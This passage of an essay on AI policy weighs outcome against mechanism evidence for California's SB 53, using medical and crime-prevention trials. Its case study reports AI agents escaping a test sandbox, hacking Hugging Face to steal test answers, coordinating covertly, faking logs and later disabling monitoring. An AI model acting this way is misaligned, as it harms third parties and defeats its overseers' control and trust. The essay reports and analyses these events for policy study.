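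Bommasani and nineteen co-authors revised the position in *Science* in July 2025. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), he said that policy should speed up the production of evidence, so that a lack of good evidence does not paralyse policymakers. He also acknowledged that people have used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation. The change in emphasis matters for the outcome standard because, if a transparency law is itself a source of evidence, a legislature that waits for evidence before passing one may never get any.

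In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to SB 1047's choice of which models to cover, criticising the bill for regulating models by their cost and size, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings. He wanted rules to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which is evidence about where the risk lies. He came close to questioning the bill's effectiveness when he warned that it might give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. But he did not ask anyone to show that the bill would reduce harm, and he wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, for which no outcome evidence existed either. According to a press release from California Senate District 11, SB 1047's supporters disputed that the bill lacked evidence even about risk.

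Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took a harder line. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks, which he considered largely hypothetical at the time. He cited the seventeen researchers in support. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a critique of such demands, also quotes him alongside the researchers, but they reserved their high standard for highly committal policy, while Casado applied his to any departure from existing rules. He had an obvious financial interest, and told Fortune (2024) that as a venture capitalist he was clearly biased.

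Casado's test is still about risk, and the attack on Hugging Face partly met it, at least for models that break into computer systems. Someone who wants proof that rules work is asking for more than any of these writers do.

### The case for the standard, premise by premise

One premise of this demand is that rules have drawbacks. Engineers who write frameworks and answer auditors could spend that time on security, and delaying a release postpones whatever good the model would do. a16z, the podcast of Casado's firm, adds that uncertainty about regulation discourages open-source releases and favours large incumbents over start-ups. Every rule has drawbacks, but their size varies enormously.

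The case also depends on plausible interventions often failing, and there is ample evidence from medicine and social policy that they do. Casado, whose examples come from computing, writes that some policies, such as building backdoors into encryption, have failed every time and may even weaken security, but he cites no evaluations. If failure is common, a legislator should not begin with much confidence in a rule just because the explanation of how it would work sounds reasonable.

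The most disputable premise is that a rule's backers should carry the burden of proof. They chose the rule, should know how it is meant to work, and want the state to impose it on others. If opponents had to prove a rule useless, nearly every rule would survive, because uselessness is very hard to prove. But backers may fail to prove their case only because developers have kept the evidence confidential.

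Even if all three premises are true, they imply only that backers should produce good evidence before a legislature imposes a costly rule. Strong mechanism evidence might meet that burden, so the premises alone don't justify the outcome standard. Someone who insists on outcome evidence must also believe that mechanism evidence is too unreliable to justify a rule. Its reliability depends on how often a rule's steps take place without producing the result.

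### Strict and moderate forms

In its strict form, the standard permits no rule without outcome evidence. In its moderate form, heavier rules need stronger evidence.

The strict form of this demand seems impossible to meet for frontier AI rules. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observed that ideally nobody will ever have evidence of real-world AI catastrophes. A legislature that wanted statistical proof that a rule halves the number of catastrophes would have to wait for about 70 to occur.

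A defender of the strict form can reply that evidence about less severe outcomes would be enough. This is partly right. If intrusions by AI models became frequent and someone independent counted them, researchers might detect the effect of a security rule within several years. But the defender would still have to explain why fewer intrusions mean fewer catastrophes, and that explanation is an argument about mechanisms. She could also look for outcome evidence from places that adopted the rule earlier, but this requires another legislature to ignore the strict form and adopt the rule first.

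Or she could accept the consequence and say that people should not bear the burden of rules that nobody can show to work. This is consistent, but evidence would then play no part in the decision, because legislators would reject every rule against rare catastrophes, whether it had a 5% or a 95% chance of working. It amounts to a decision not to regulate such risks until disasters are common, and that decision needs its own defence.

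The moderate form avoids these problems. The seventeen researchers applied the same idea to evidence of risk when they singled out highly committal policy, and a legislature can extend it to evidence that a rule works. On this view, mechanism evidence might be enough to keep SB 53's duty to publish a framework, but the power to order an emergency shutdown that Newsom's experts recommended in November would need considerably more evidence.

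Transformer favours a related idea, the *if-then commitment*, under which a developer must adopt a specified safeguard once tests show that its model has a specified dangerous capability. Companies then bear the heavier burden only when there is evidence of the risk. The tests don't show that the safeguard works, so the moderate form would require separate evidence that it does.

Nobody has worked out how much evidence a given burden requires, so two legislators could both endorse the moderate form and still disagree about every rule in force. The moderate form also favours light rules, which need little evidence to pass. A rule may be light because developers can meet it without changing what they do.

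## When a mechanism works and the outcome does not follow

Someone who refuses to keep a rule based only on evidence that its mechanism works has to believe that interventions often work as designed but don't produce the intended outcome. Weiss calls this theory failure. The best-documented cases come from medicine and crime prevention, where researchers could run randomised trials. In the two most famous cases, the intervention increased the harm it was meant to prevent.

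### The drugs that steadied the heartbeat

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. People with these ventricular arrhythmias are almost four times as likely to die of cardiac complications. In the 1980s doctors had three drugs that suppressed the extra beats: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. They reasoned that a steadier heartbeat would mean fewer deaths. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, by Fleming and DeMets, recounts that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the drugs for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias before anyone had tested whether they saved lives. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them.

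The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing the assumption in June 1987. Doctors first gave patients a drug openly to see whether it suppressed their extra beats, according to Veeva's copy of the trial's record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Only patients who responded were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo, so the trial left out nearly everyone in whom the first step of the mechanism had failed.

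In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reported the final count after an average of ten months: 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
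|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, even though the drugs suppressed it. Moricizine did no better. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of the 665 patients who took it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 who did not.

Anyone applying the mechanism standard in 1987 would have kept prescribing these drugs. The mechanism was credible, and a doctor could watch the extra beats disappear from a patient's heart trace. Doctors were unlikely to discover the mistake in ordinary practice, because people who have had a heart attack often die anyway, and there was little reason to blame a drug that had visibly steadied the heart.

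The one earlier warning came from a 1980 trial of lorcainide, a related drug, in which 9 of 49 treated patients died, compared with one patient on placebo. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of unpublished trials, reports that the investigators attributed the difference to chance. The drug's development ended for commercial reasons, and the results weren't published until 1993. Frontier AI developers can also leave an unfavorable test result unpublished when they abandon a model, for equally innocent reasons.

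### How a surrogate fails

A *surrogate* is a measurable stand-in for the outcome that matters. In CAST, extra heartbeats were the surrogate for survival. The two were correlated, but as Fleming and DeMets wrote, "a correlate does not a surrogate make". A treatment's effect on the surrogate has to predict its effect on the outcome, which is a much stronger condition. They list four reasons why it may not, and the right-hand column adds a hypothetical equivalent for AI rules.

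| Why the surrogate misleads | What this could look like under a frontier AI rule |
|---|---|
| It accompanies the harm but does not cause it | Careful developers write detailed safety frameworks. A law makes every developer write one, and nobody becomes more careful |
| The harm has several causes, and the intervention affects only the one that the surrogate tracks | A developer stops its model from helping with weapons, and the attacker uses another company's model |
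| The intervention works by a route that the surrogate does not register | Protection for whistleblowers makes managers more careful, so employees have less to report and complaints stay at zero |
| The intervention has other effects, unrelated to the process it targets | A developer delays a model, and its customers switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards |

Fleming and DeMets think unintended effects are usually the most plausible explanation when a surrogate fails. They admit they can only speculate about particular cases, because nobody fully understands the causes even in retrospect. CAST's investigators could not explain the extra deaths.

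Trials of cholesterol treatments show how an unintended effect can cancel an intended one. An analysis of 50 trials found that treatment lowered cholesterol by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial of simvastatin, cholesterol fell by 25% and total mortality by 30%. So a surrogate such as cholesterol can predict outcomes well for one treatment and poorly for another, even when both treatments move it in the same direction.

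A frontier developer might lower a model's score on a dangerous-capability test, such as one of biological knowledge, by removing hazardous material from its training data. The score could also fall because the developer trained the model to refuse, or because the model recognises the test and underperforms. The effects on misuse would likely differ, since a determined user may get around a refusal but cannot extract knowledge the model lacks. A regulator would need to know why the score fell before treating it as strong evidence that the risk of misuse had fallen.

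Surrogates can also make an effective treatment look useless. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get dangerous infections because their immune cells engulf bacteria without killing them. Researchers planned a short trial of interferon-gamma that would have measured only whether the cells killed more bacteria, but they redesigned it before it began to track infections too. The drug cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the cells' ability to kill bacteria, so it would have looked like a failure in the original trial. People who apply the mechanism standard could likewise reject a good AI rule if they watch for the wrong mechanism.

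The HIV trials of the early 1990s allow a rough estimate of how much evidence a surrogate provides. Researchers used the number of CD4 cells, a kind of immune cell, as a surrogate for progression to AIDS or death. Fleming and DeMets report that the CD4 count improved significantly in 7 of the 8 trials in which treatment helped patients, and also in 6 of the 8 in which it did not. The likelihood ratio is (7 ÷ 8) ÷ (6 ÷ 8), or about 1.17. If a doctor had started with a 0.30 probability that a treatment worked, a better CD4 count should have raised it only to 0.33. The CD4 count directly measures the patient's immune system and is on the causal path of the disease, yet it was hardly more informative than the published safety framework in the earlier illustration. With only sixteen trials the ratio is imprecise, but a better CD4 count was clearly far from decisive evidence that a treatment worked.

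### Prison visits that increased crime

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began a programme called Scared Straight. Teenagers who had broken the law, or seemed likely to, visited the prison, and the inmates described life there in frightening detail to deter them from crime. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 participants stayed out of trouble for the next three months, but it did not compare them with similar teenagers who had not visited. More than 30 jurisdictions copied the programme.

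*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviewed nine trials of such visits in eight American states. Researchers had assigned the 946 young people in these trials to a visit or no visit, either at random or by a similar method. Seven of the trials reported how many reoffended. Across those seven, a visit multiplied the odds of reoffending by about 1.7 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.6). If 30% of teenagers would have reoffended without a visit, about 42% would reoffend after one.

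The New Jersey trial had the worst result, with 41% of the teenagers who visited committing new offences, compared with 11% of those who did not. It also had a serious flaw, in that three of the eleven agencies that referred teenagers did not assign them correctly. When the reviewers excluded this trial, the multiplier fell to about 1.5, but the harm remained statistically significant.

Only two of the seven trials had statistically significant results on their own, so most states looking at their own results could have concluded that the visits made no clear difference. The evidence of harm was convincing only when researchers pooled trials from several places, and frontier AI has no comparable set of trials to pool.

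Poor implementation does not explain the results. None of the evaluators reported problems with it, which is believable because the programme was simple. In California's version, the intermediate steps seemed to go well. Participants scored better than the control group on all eight of the evaluator's attitude measures, but 81% of them were arrested within a year, compared with 67% of the controls. The difference in arrests could be due to chance, but the attitude scores still could not have served as evidence that the visits reduced crime.

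The reviewers do not know why the visits backfired. They had suspected that the most brutal presentations provoked the worst behaviour, but one of the largest increases in offending came from a Michigan programme that was only a tour. The original trials did not collect the data needed to test an explanation. Evaluators can learn from outcomes that a programme is harmful without learning how to fix it.

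Arnold Shapiro, who produced the documentary, defended the programme by pointing out that all the trials date from 1992 or earlier and saying that it has since changed. Prison staff also told the reviewers that the findings did not apply to their own version. Either claim could be true, and Pawson and Tilley's realists would take the second seriously. But the trials tested versions ranging from shouting to quiet discussion, and the harm did not diminish over the years. The reviewers seem right that anyone who runs a different version should show that it is different and then test it. California's officials responded to the bad results by ending the evaluation and keeping the programme.

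### Whether a causal claim needs both kinds of evidence

*Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (Russo and Williamson, 2007) gives outcomes and mechanisms equal standing, though CAST and Scared Straight could suggest that only outcomes count. Philosophers of medicine have argued about this since the paper appeared. According to its *Russo-Williamson thesis*, establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires establishing both that the cause and effect are correlated, after allowing for other factors that might explain the link, and that some mechanism can account for the correlation.

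The case for looking at mechanisms is that a correlation can have explanations besides causation, such as chance, a hidden common cause, or two trends that happen to rise together. If one thing does cause another, some mechanism connects them. *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson, 2019) gives the example of mobile phones and cancer. The largest study found that the heaviest users had more of certain cancers, and a large Swedish study had similar results. The International Agency for Research on Cancer still did not consider the causal claim established, partly because the evidence for any mechanism was weak. Chance or bias seemed a better explanation for the results.

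The thesis helps explain the mistake with the heart drugs. Doctors knew that the drugs suppressed extra beats and that people with extra beats died more often, but they had not established a correlation between taking the drugs and surviving. Supporters of SB 53 can likewise point to the frameworks the law requires and to reasons for thinking that careful developers cause fewer disasters, but not to a correlation between the law and fewer disasters.

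Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, objects that the thesis asks for too much. Doctors prescribed aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, and they still do not fully understand how general anaesthesia works. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis showed that antiseptic procedures reduced fatal infections among new mothers. His colleagues rejected the finding, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain it, and many mothers and babies died as a result. Requiring a mechanism can therefore lead people to reject measures that work, much as requiring outcome evidence can.

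Howick also argues that adding a mechanism does not make a weak correlation safe to rely on. Early studies found that women who took hormone replacement therapy had fewer fatal heart attacks, and researchers had a detailed account of how oestrogen might protect the heart. Then a randomised trial suggested that the therapy increased such deaths, at least in women over 60. The early studies had already shown that women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide. The therapy could not explain that difference, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

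Williamson replies that the thesis requires only evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of how it works. If enough good trials agree on a large effect that nothing else could explain, some mechanism must be responsible. Trials of aspirin can establish this without revealing what aspirin does in the body. Howick considers this circular, because if a good trial is enough to show that a mechanism exists, it was already enough to establish the cause, and the extra requirement adds nothing.

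Howick's point is strong where trials are excellent, but Williamson has a case in which the requirement for a mechanism does matter. A randomised trial published in 2001 found that patients had shorter hospital stays if someone prayed for them several years after they had left. Almost nobody believes this, and Williamson thinks that is because no known mechanism could produce the effect. Howick thinks the trial fails by ordinary statistical standards, because it measured several outcomes, the differences were tiny, and the death rate was similar in both groups. Both explanations are probably right, but most readers surely dismissed the result before they checked the statistics, and they were justified in doing so.

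*Mechanistic evidence* (Illari, 2011) argues that the thesis is ambiguous, and that two weaker versions of it deserve support while the stronger ones do not. The weaker version relevant here is that evidence of mechanisms and evidence of correlations guard against different mistakes, so someone who has only one should be less confident than someone who has both.

Yafeng Shan and Williamson have since extended the thesis to the social sciences under the name *Evidential Pluralism*. They hold that establishing that a policy works normally requires both a correlation and a mechanism, and that reviewers should assess studies of both kinds together where available. A reviewer of Scared Straight would have read the arrest figures together with research on how teenagers respond to threats. A reviewer of SB 53 would find almost no evidence of correlation. An evidential pluralist should therefore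 say that nobody has established that the law works, however many frameworks developers publish.

That does not mean that the legislature should repeal it. Williamson separates establishing a claim from acting on it as a precaution. If an action has few downsides, or failing to act could be very harmful, it may be reasonable to go ahead before anyone has shown that it works. Advocates of the outcome standard tend to treat these as the same question. But Williamson's exception assumes that the action is known to have few downsides, and a doctor in 1987 might have wrongly believed that about a pill.

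He also thinks that people can sometimes establish a cause without a randomised trial. Newborn babies with a certain lung condition survived about 20% of the time under ordinary care and about 80% of the time on a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. Researchers still ran at least five trials, and babies in the control groups died. Those trials were arguably unnecessary because doctors both understood the machine's mechanism in detail and had seen an enormous effect, neither of which is yet true of any frontier AI rule.

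### Results that do not travel

If California somehow obtained excellent outcome evidence for SB 53, Illinois would still have to ask whether it applied there. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that a trial shows only that a policy worked somewhere. It will work elsewhere only if the *supporting factors* are present, meaning the other conditions the policy needs to have its effect. A match lights a fire only where there is oxygen and dry fuel, so a trial in a dry forest does not show what will happen in a wet one.

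Her best-known example also involves California. A large experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s found that pupils learned more in smaller classes. California cut class sizes across the state in 1996, but it had too few qualified teachers and spare classrooms. Schools hired inexperienced staff and converted rooms used for other purposes, and evaluators could not show a clear benefit. Tennessee's trial was sound, but it could not establish which local conditions the result depended on. Finding that out required some understanding of why small classes help.

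Even CAST's result may have been applied too broadly. The trial enrolled people who had had a heart attack, but *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that medical guidelines then extended the warning to patients with other kinds of structural heart disease without relevant data. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* adds that doctors switched to alternatives that also had serious side effects. For people whose irregular beats start in the upper part of the heart, *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* cites a comparison in which 236 patients on flecainide survived about as well as 154 patients at a research clinic. That comparison was small and not randomised, so it is weak reassurance. Still, it is fair to ask whether the warning should apply to patients unlike those in CAST, and the trial's death toll cannot settle that without some idea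 of why flecainide killed people.

Outcome evidence for one frontier AI rule would have the same limitation. Suppose that incident reporting prevented accidents in California because an analyst at the Office of Emergency Services recognised a recurring fault and warned every developer. DIGIT in New York could copy the statute word for word and prevent no accidents if it had no such analyst. Even in California, a result from 2026 might not apply to the models of 2028. Historical comparisons with other industries, which Bommasani and colleagues recommended, depend on supporting factors too. Someone who cites aviation has to ask whether AI developers resemble airlines in the respects that made reporting useful. An advocate of the outcome standard therefore has to reason about mechanisms or run a new trial in every state and for every generation of models.

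### What carries over to frontier AI rules

A trial can detect a difference in deaths among heart patients within two years because there are many patients and they die often enough. If only twelve people had taken encainide or flecainide, as many as there are developers with published frameworks, there would have been a 35% chance at CAST's death rate that none of them died in ten months. Their doctors would have seen twelve steady heartbeats and perhaps no deaths, and would have had good reason to be pleased with the drugs. People judging SB 53 are in roughly the same position, except that AI disasters should be much rarer than deaths after a heart attack.

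The famous cases are a poor guide to how often plausible mechanisms fail, because they are famous for surprising people. The HIV trials are a better sample, since Fleming and DeMets counted both successes and failures. Of the 13 trials in which the CD4 count improved, 7 also showed a benefit to patients. But researchers usually run trials when they are in doubt, so even this sample probably makes mechanisms look less reliable than they are in general. It would be a mistake to apply the figure to AI laws, but they too could bring no benefit even when a close, measurable mechanism is observed to work.

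This risk varies between duties. When OpenAI trains a model without live internet access, the safeguard prevents attacks in a direct and well-understood way. A published framework has to influence several people before it can prevent anything, and nobody has a tested theory of how they will respond. Evidence that developers are carrying out the required steps is therefore much more useful for isolated training than for published frameworks. Isolation can still have unintended effects. For example, a developer that never sees its models online during training might miss a warning sign.

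The earlier calculations compared a rule that works with one that does nothing. They left out a third possibility, that a rule makes outcomes worse, as the heart drugs and the prison visits did. Suppose a legislator assigns a probability of 0.30 to the rule helping, 0.60 to it doing nothing and 0.10 to it doing harm. She then learns that a developer has delayed a release because of a test result. As before, the probability of such a delay is 0.30 if the rule helps and 0.05 if it does nothing. It is also 0.30 if the rule does harm through the delays it causes.

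| | Before the delay | After the delay |
|---|---|---|
| The rule helps | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| The rule does nothing | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| The rule does harm | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Her estimate of the chance that the rule helps doubles, and so does her estimate of the chance that it does harm. The delay is good evidence that the rule has an effect, but not that the effect is beneficial, just as the disappearance of extra beats proved only that flecainide was acting on the heart. More delays would not help her decide between the two. She would have to find out whether the developer repaired the model during the delays, and which models its customers used in the meantime.

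## A test case: California's law and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Few events in 2026 came closer to the harm that frontier AI rules are meant to prevent. State officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. California is now suing the company, apparently under older laws.

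### What happened and who revealed it

OpenAI was giving the agents a cybersecurity test in an environment it believed was isolated. They got out onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate secretly, and that 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. Much of this comes from METR, a research nonprofit that OpenAI allowed to investigate.

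Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026). OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar breakouts. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another, undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, published their review in late August. OpenAI had let them examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how it responded to the failure. Their review therefore contains much more about the agents than about what managers knew and did, although the latter matters most for judging SB 53.

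### Whether SB 53 covered the attack

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025*, lists four kinds.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|
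| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The law names autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control, but only where more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, are at stake |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no known injury |
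| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The text supports Snow on the first three, but the fourth is less clear. The fourth exempts only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so the agents' fake logs may fall outside the exemption. Officials could still argue that the deception did not show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, a phrase the statute does not define.

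Outsiders also struggle to confirm that a model is a "frontier model," because they can only estimate how much computing its developer used. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* claimed that no current model exceeded the law's threshold, whereas the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited estimates that a few did.

Even if OpenAI did not have to report the attack, other parts of SB 53 applied to it, assuming its models were large enough. The law required its framework to cover the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight, and barred the company from making materially misleading statements about following the framework. If OpenAI promised closer monitoring in the framework than its staff carried out, it broke the law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

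Under the office's reading of the law, its first summary of incidents could also omit the Hugging Face attack. Legislators might receive a report that lists no incidents for a year in which agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems.

The statute does require California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The department does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, the one that kept the attack out of the reporting system.

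### The calls for amendment

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said in February that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). After the attack, he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered it and that critics who had called the risks science fiction were wrong.

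Even if SB 1047 would have covered the attack, it might not have prevented it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, offered a possible mechanism when he argued that the bill would have required audits and additional measures against losses of control. An auditor might have found the flaw in OpenAI's test environment, or might have missed it as OpenAI's engineers did.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That aim is sensible, because too many minor reports could hide the important ones, but it is a weak reason to exempt from reporting an attack by hundreds of agents that their developer could not control.

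On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to do so. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin says the company once fought SB 53 and has now reversed its position. Diario TI is more cautious, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom warned about fragmented regulation without naming SB 53.

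OpenAI's proposal fits the July attack closely and may be too narrow as a result. It might not cover agents that hijack a website without exposing anything confidential, or agents that disable their own developer's monitoring. The passages in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* also call for monitoring but not for reports to the state, so a developer could comply, discover an attack and still tell no one.

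No amendment to the definition of a critical safety incident appears to have passed by early December 2026, although Newsom's experts have recommended a wider reporting duty.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* says Bonta's suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law.

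Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped before the attack, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, reports a further allegation that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta calls these "known incidents", but they may vary greatly in severity, so the figure does not mean 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face. The attorney general's office also called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

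No court is known to have ruled on these allegations. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

None of these news reports mentions a claim under SB 53, but the complaint may still include one. The Unfair Competition Law covers illegal business practices as well as fraudulent ones, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), so Bonta's lawyers could cite a breach of SB 53 as part of their claim under that law.

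If the state left SB 53 out of its suit, it may have found no breach, or it may have preferred the older laws. SB 53 provides only for civil penalties when a developer breaches its safety duties. Engadget reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to match SB 53's maximum of $1 million for one. But he also wants a court order making OpenAI monitor its models and secure its test environments, which could directly change how it tests them. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that he wants the company to give up profits from the practices he considers risky. A suit under other laws is therefore weak evidence that SB 53 was useless, especially since its duties expressly add to those under existing law.

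### What kind of failure this was

The lessons of the attack may differ from one duty to another. For incident reporting, the best explanation is a gap in the law's scope. If the Office of Emergency Services read the law correctly, OpenAI had no duty to report, so this was not an implementation failure. It was not a theory failure either, because nobody learned whether a report would have helped. The gap may partly reflect legislative compromise, since critics had already said that amendments to SB 53 left loopholes, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

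Suppose a legislator initially thought the definition was equally likely to capture 80% or 20% of serious losses of control. Learning that it missed this attack should lower her confidence in the 80% figure from 0.50 to 0.20. Mission Local reports that the definition also didn't cover the breakouts at Anthropic and Meta. Those should lower her confidence less than independent misses would, because the definition may have excluded all of these incidents for the same reason, that nobody was hurt.

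Implementation may still have failed, since OpenAI might have had a duty to report under the fourth definition or might have broken its own framework. A later case could be a better test of that definition. In early October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents were not in an evaluation, so the exemption would be harder to invoke, although the state would still have to show deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk. The public cannot easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report with the state, because such reports are confidential.

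Theory failure is a serious possibility for the duty to have a framework. OpenAI may have followed its framework and the agents escaped anyway. Constantin reports that the company is rewriting its safety rules because of the breakout, which would make sense if the old rules were inadequate. But a company might also rewrite good rules that its staff had ignored, if only to reassure the public.

This evidence can't establish whether SB 53 has reduced harm overall, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without it. In the earlier illustration, a working rule halved each developer's yearly chance of a serious incident from 20% to 10%. Twelve developers accumulate seven developer-years between January and the end of July. The chance of at least one serious incident in that time would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or 0.52, if the rule worked, and 1 − 0.8⁷, or 0.79, if it did not. One attack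 would therefore lower a legislator's confidence in the rule only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.22. If serious incidents are much more common than this, as Bonta's figure of 80 might suggest, at least one was almost certain whether or not the rule worked, and the attack is hardly evidence.

Under the mechanism standard, legislators have good reason to change the definition, because they can identify which step never began. They should not treat the July attack as evidence that incident reporting works or that a wider reporting duty would have prevented the attack. If the German website incident had been reportable and OpenAI had discovered it promptly, the state could have received a report before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already noticed irregular activity in May, so a report would have helped only if officials had understood the danger and persuaded or forced the company to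 act.

Under the outcome standard, the attack does not show that SB 53 failed. But legislators also could not approve OpenAI's amendment or a revived SB 1047, because nobody has shown that either would reduce attacks. Someone who cites the July attack as proof that California needs one of them is relying on an argument about mechanisms.

### Whether disclosure duties helped outsiders respond

Ziosi and her co-authors expect SB 53 to generate evidence for legislators, but the public learned about the year's most prominent loss of control from OpenAI's announcement and from researchers who investigated with the company's permission, rather than through the law. Journalists uncovered another case. Members of Congress demanded records, with little success. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday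 Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). In November, Bonta's office said OpenAI still had not answered its detailed questions.

OpenAI's announcement may not have been entirely voluntary. Hugging Face had found the intrusion on its own servers, so OpenAI could hardly expect it to stay secret. OpenAI may also have had obligations to Bonta. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an item in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks relaying Politico, reports that the company made binding security commitments when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. Those commitments could have influenced its disclosures more than SB 53 did, though no public evidence shows that either was decisive.

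The evidence that SB 53 helped is indirect. The law gave legislators a responsible agency to question at the August hearing and a specific definition to criticise. It may also help Bonta, who claims that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. If some of those promises appear in documents that SB 53 requires, the law gave him a public text to compare with the company's conduct. But OpenAI might have made the same promises voluntarily.

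Several facts would help to separate these explanations:

| What an evaluator would need to know | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Why the Office of Emergency Services thought the fourth definition did not apply | Whether the law had a gap or officials misread it |
| What OpenAI's framework required in July, and whether staff complied | Implementation failure if they did not; theory failure if they did and the attack still happened |
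| What OpenAI told the state about risks from internal use before July, and who read it | Whether OpenAI withheld a warning or officials failed to act on one |
| Why OpenAI announced the attack when it did | Whether SB 53, another legal duty or the victim's knowledge prompted the disclosure |
| How often comparable incidents occurred before 2026, and how much testing companies did in each period | Whether attacks became rarer, though not whether SB 53 was the reason |

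The lawsuit could produce some of this evidence if the court orders OpenAI to hand over internal records, but a settlement might keep them private. A verdict against OpenAI would establish only what the company did wrong. To estimate SB 53's effect on attacks, researchers would still need comparable records from other developers and from the years before the law.

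## How ineffective rules become entrenched

If nobody can estimate SB 53's effect on attacks, California may keep the law for as long as developers visibly comply with it. The main argument against the mechanism standard is that useless rules survive this way. Companies can take visible steps with little effort, the people who appraise a rule reward what they can see, and a rule they judge successful gains defenders and displaces alternatives. If all of this is true, ineffective rules will normally survive under the standard.

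### Structures kept apart from the work

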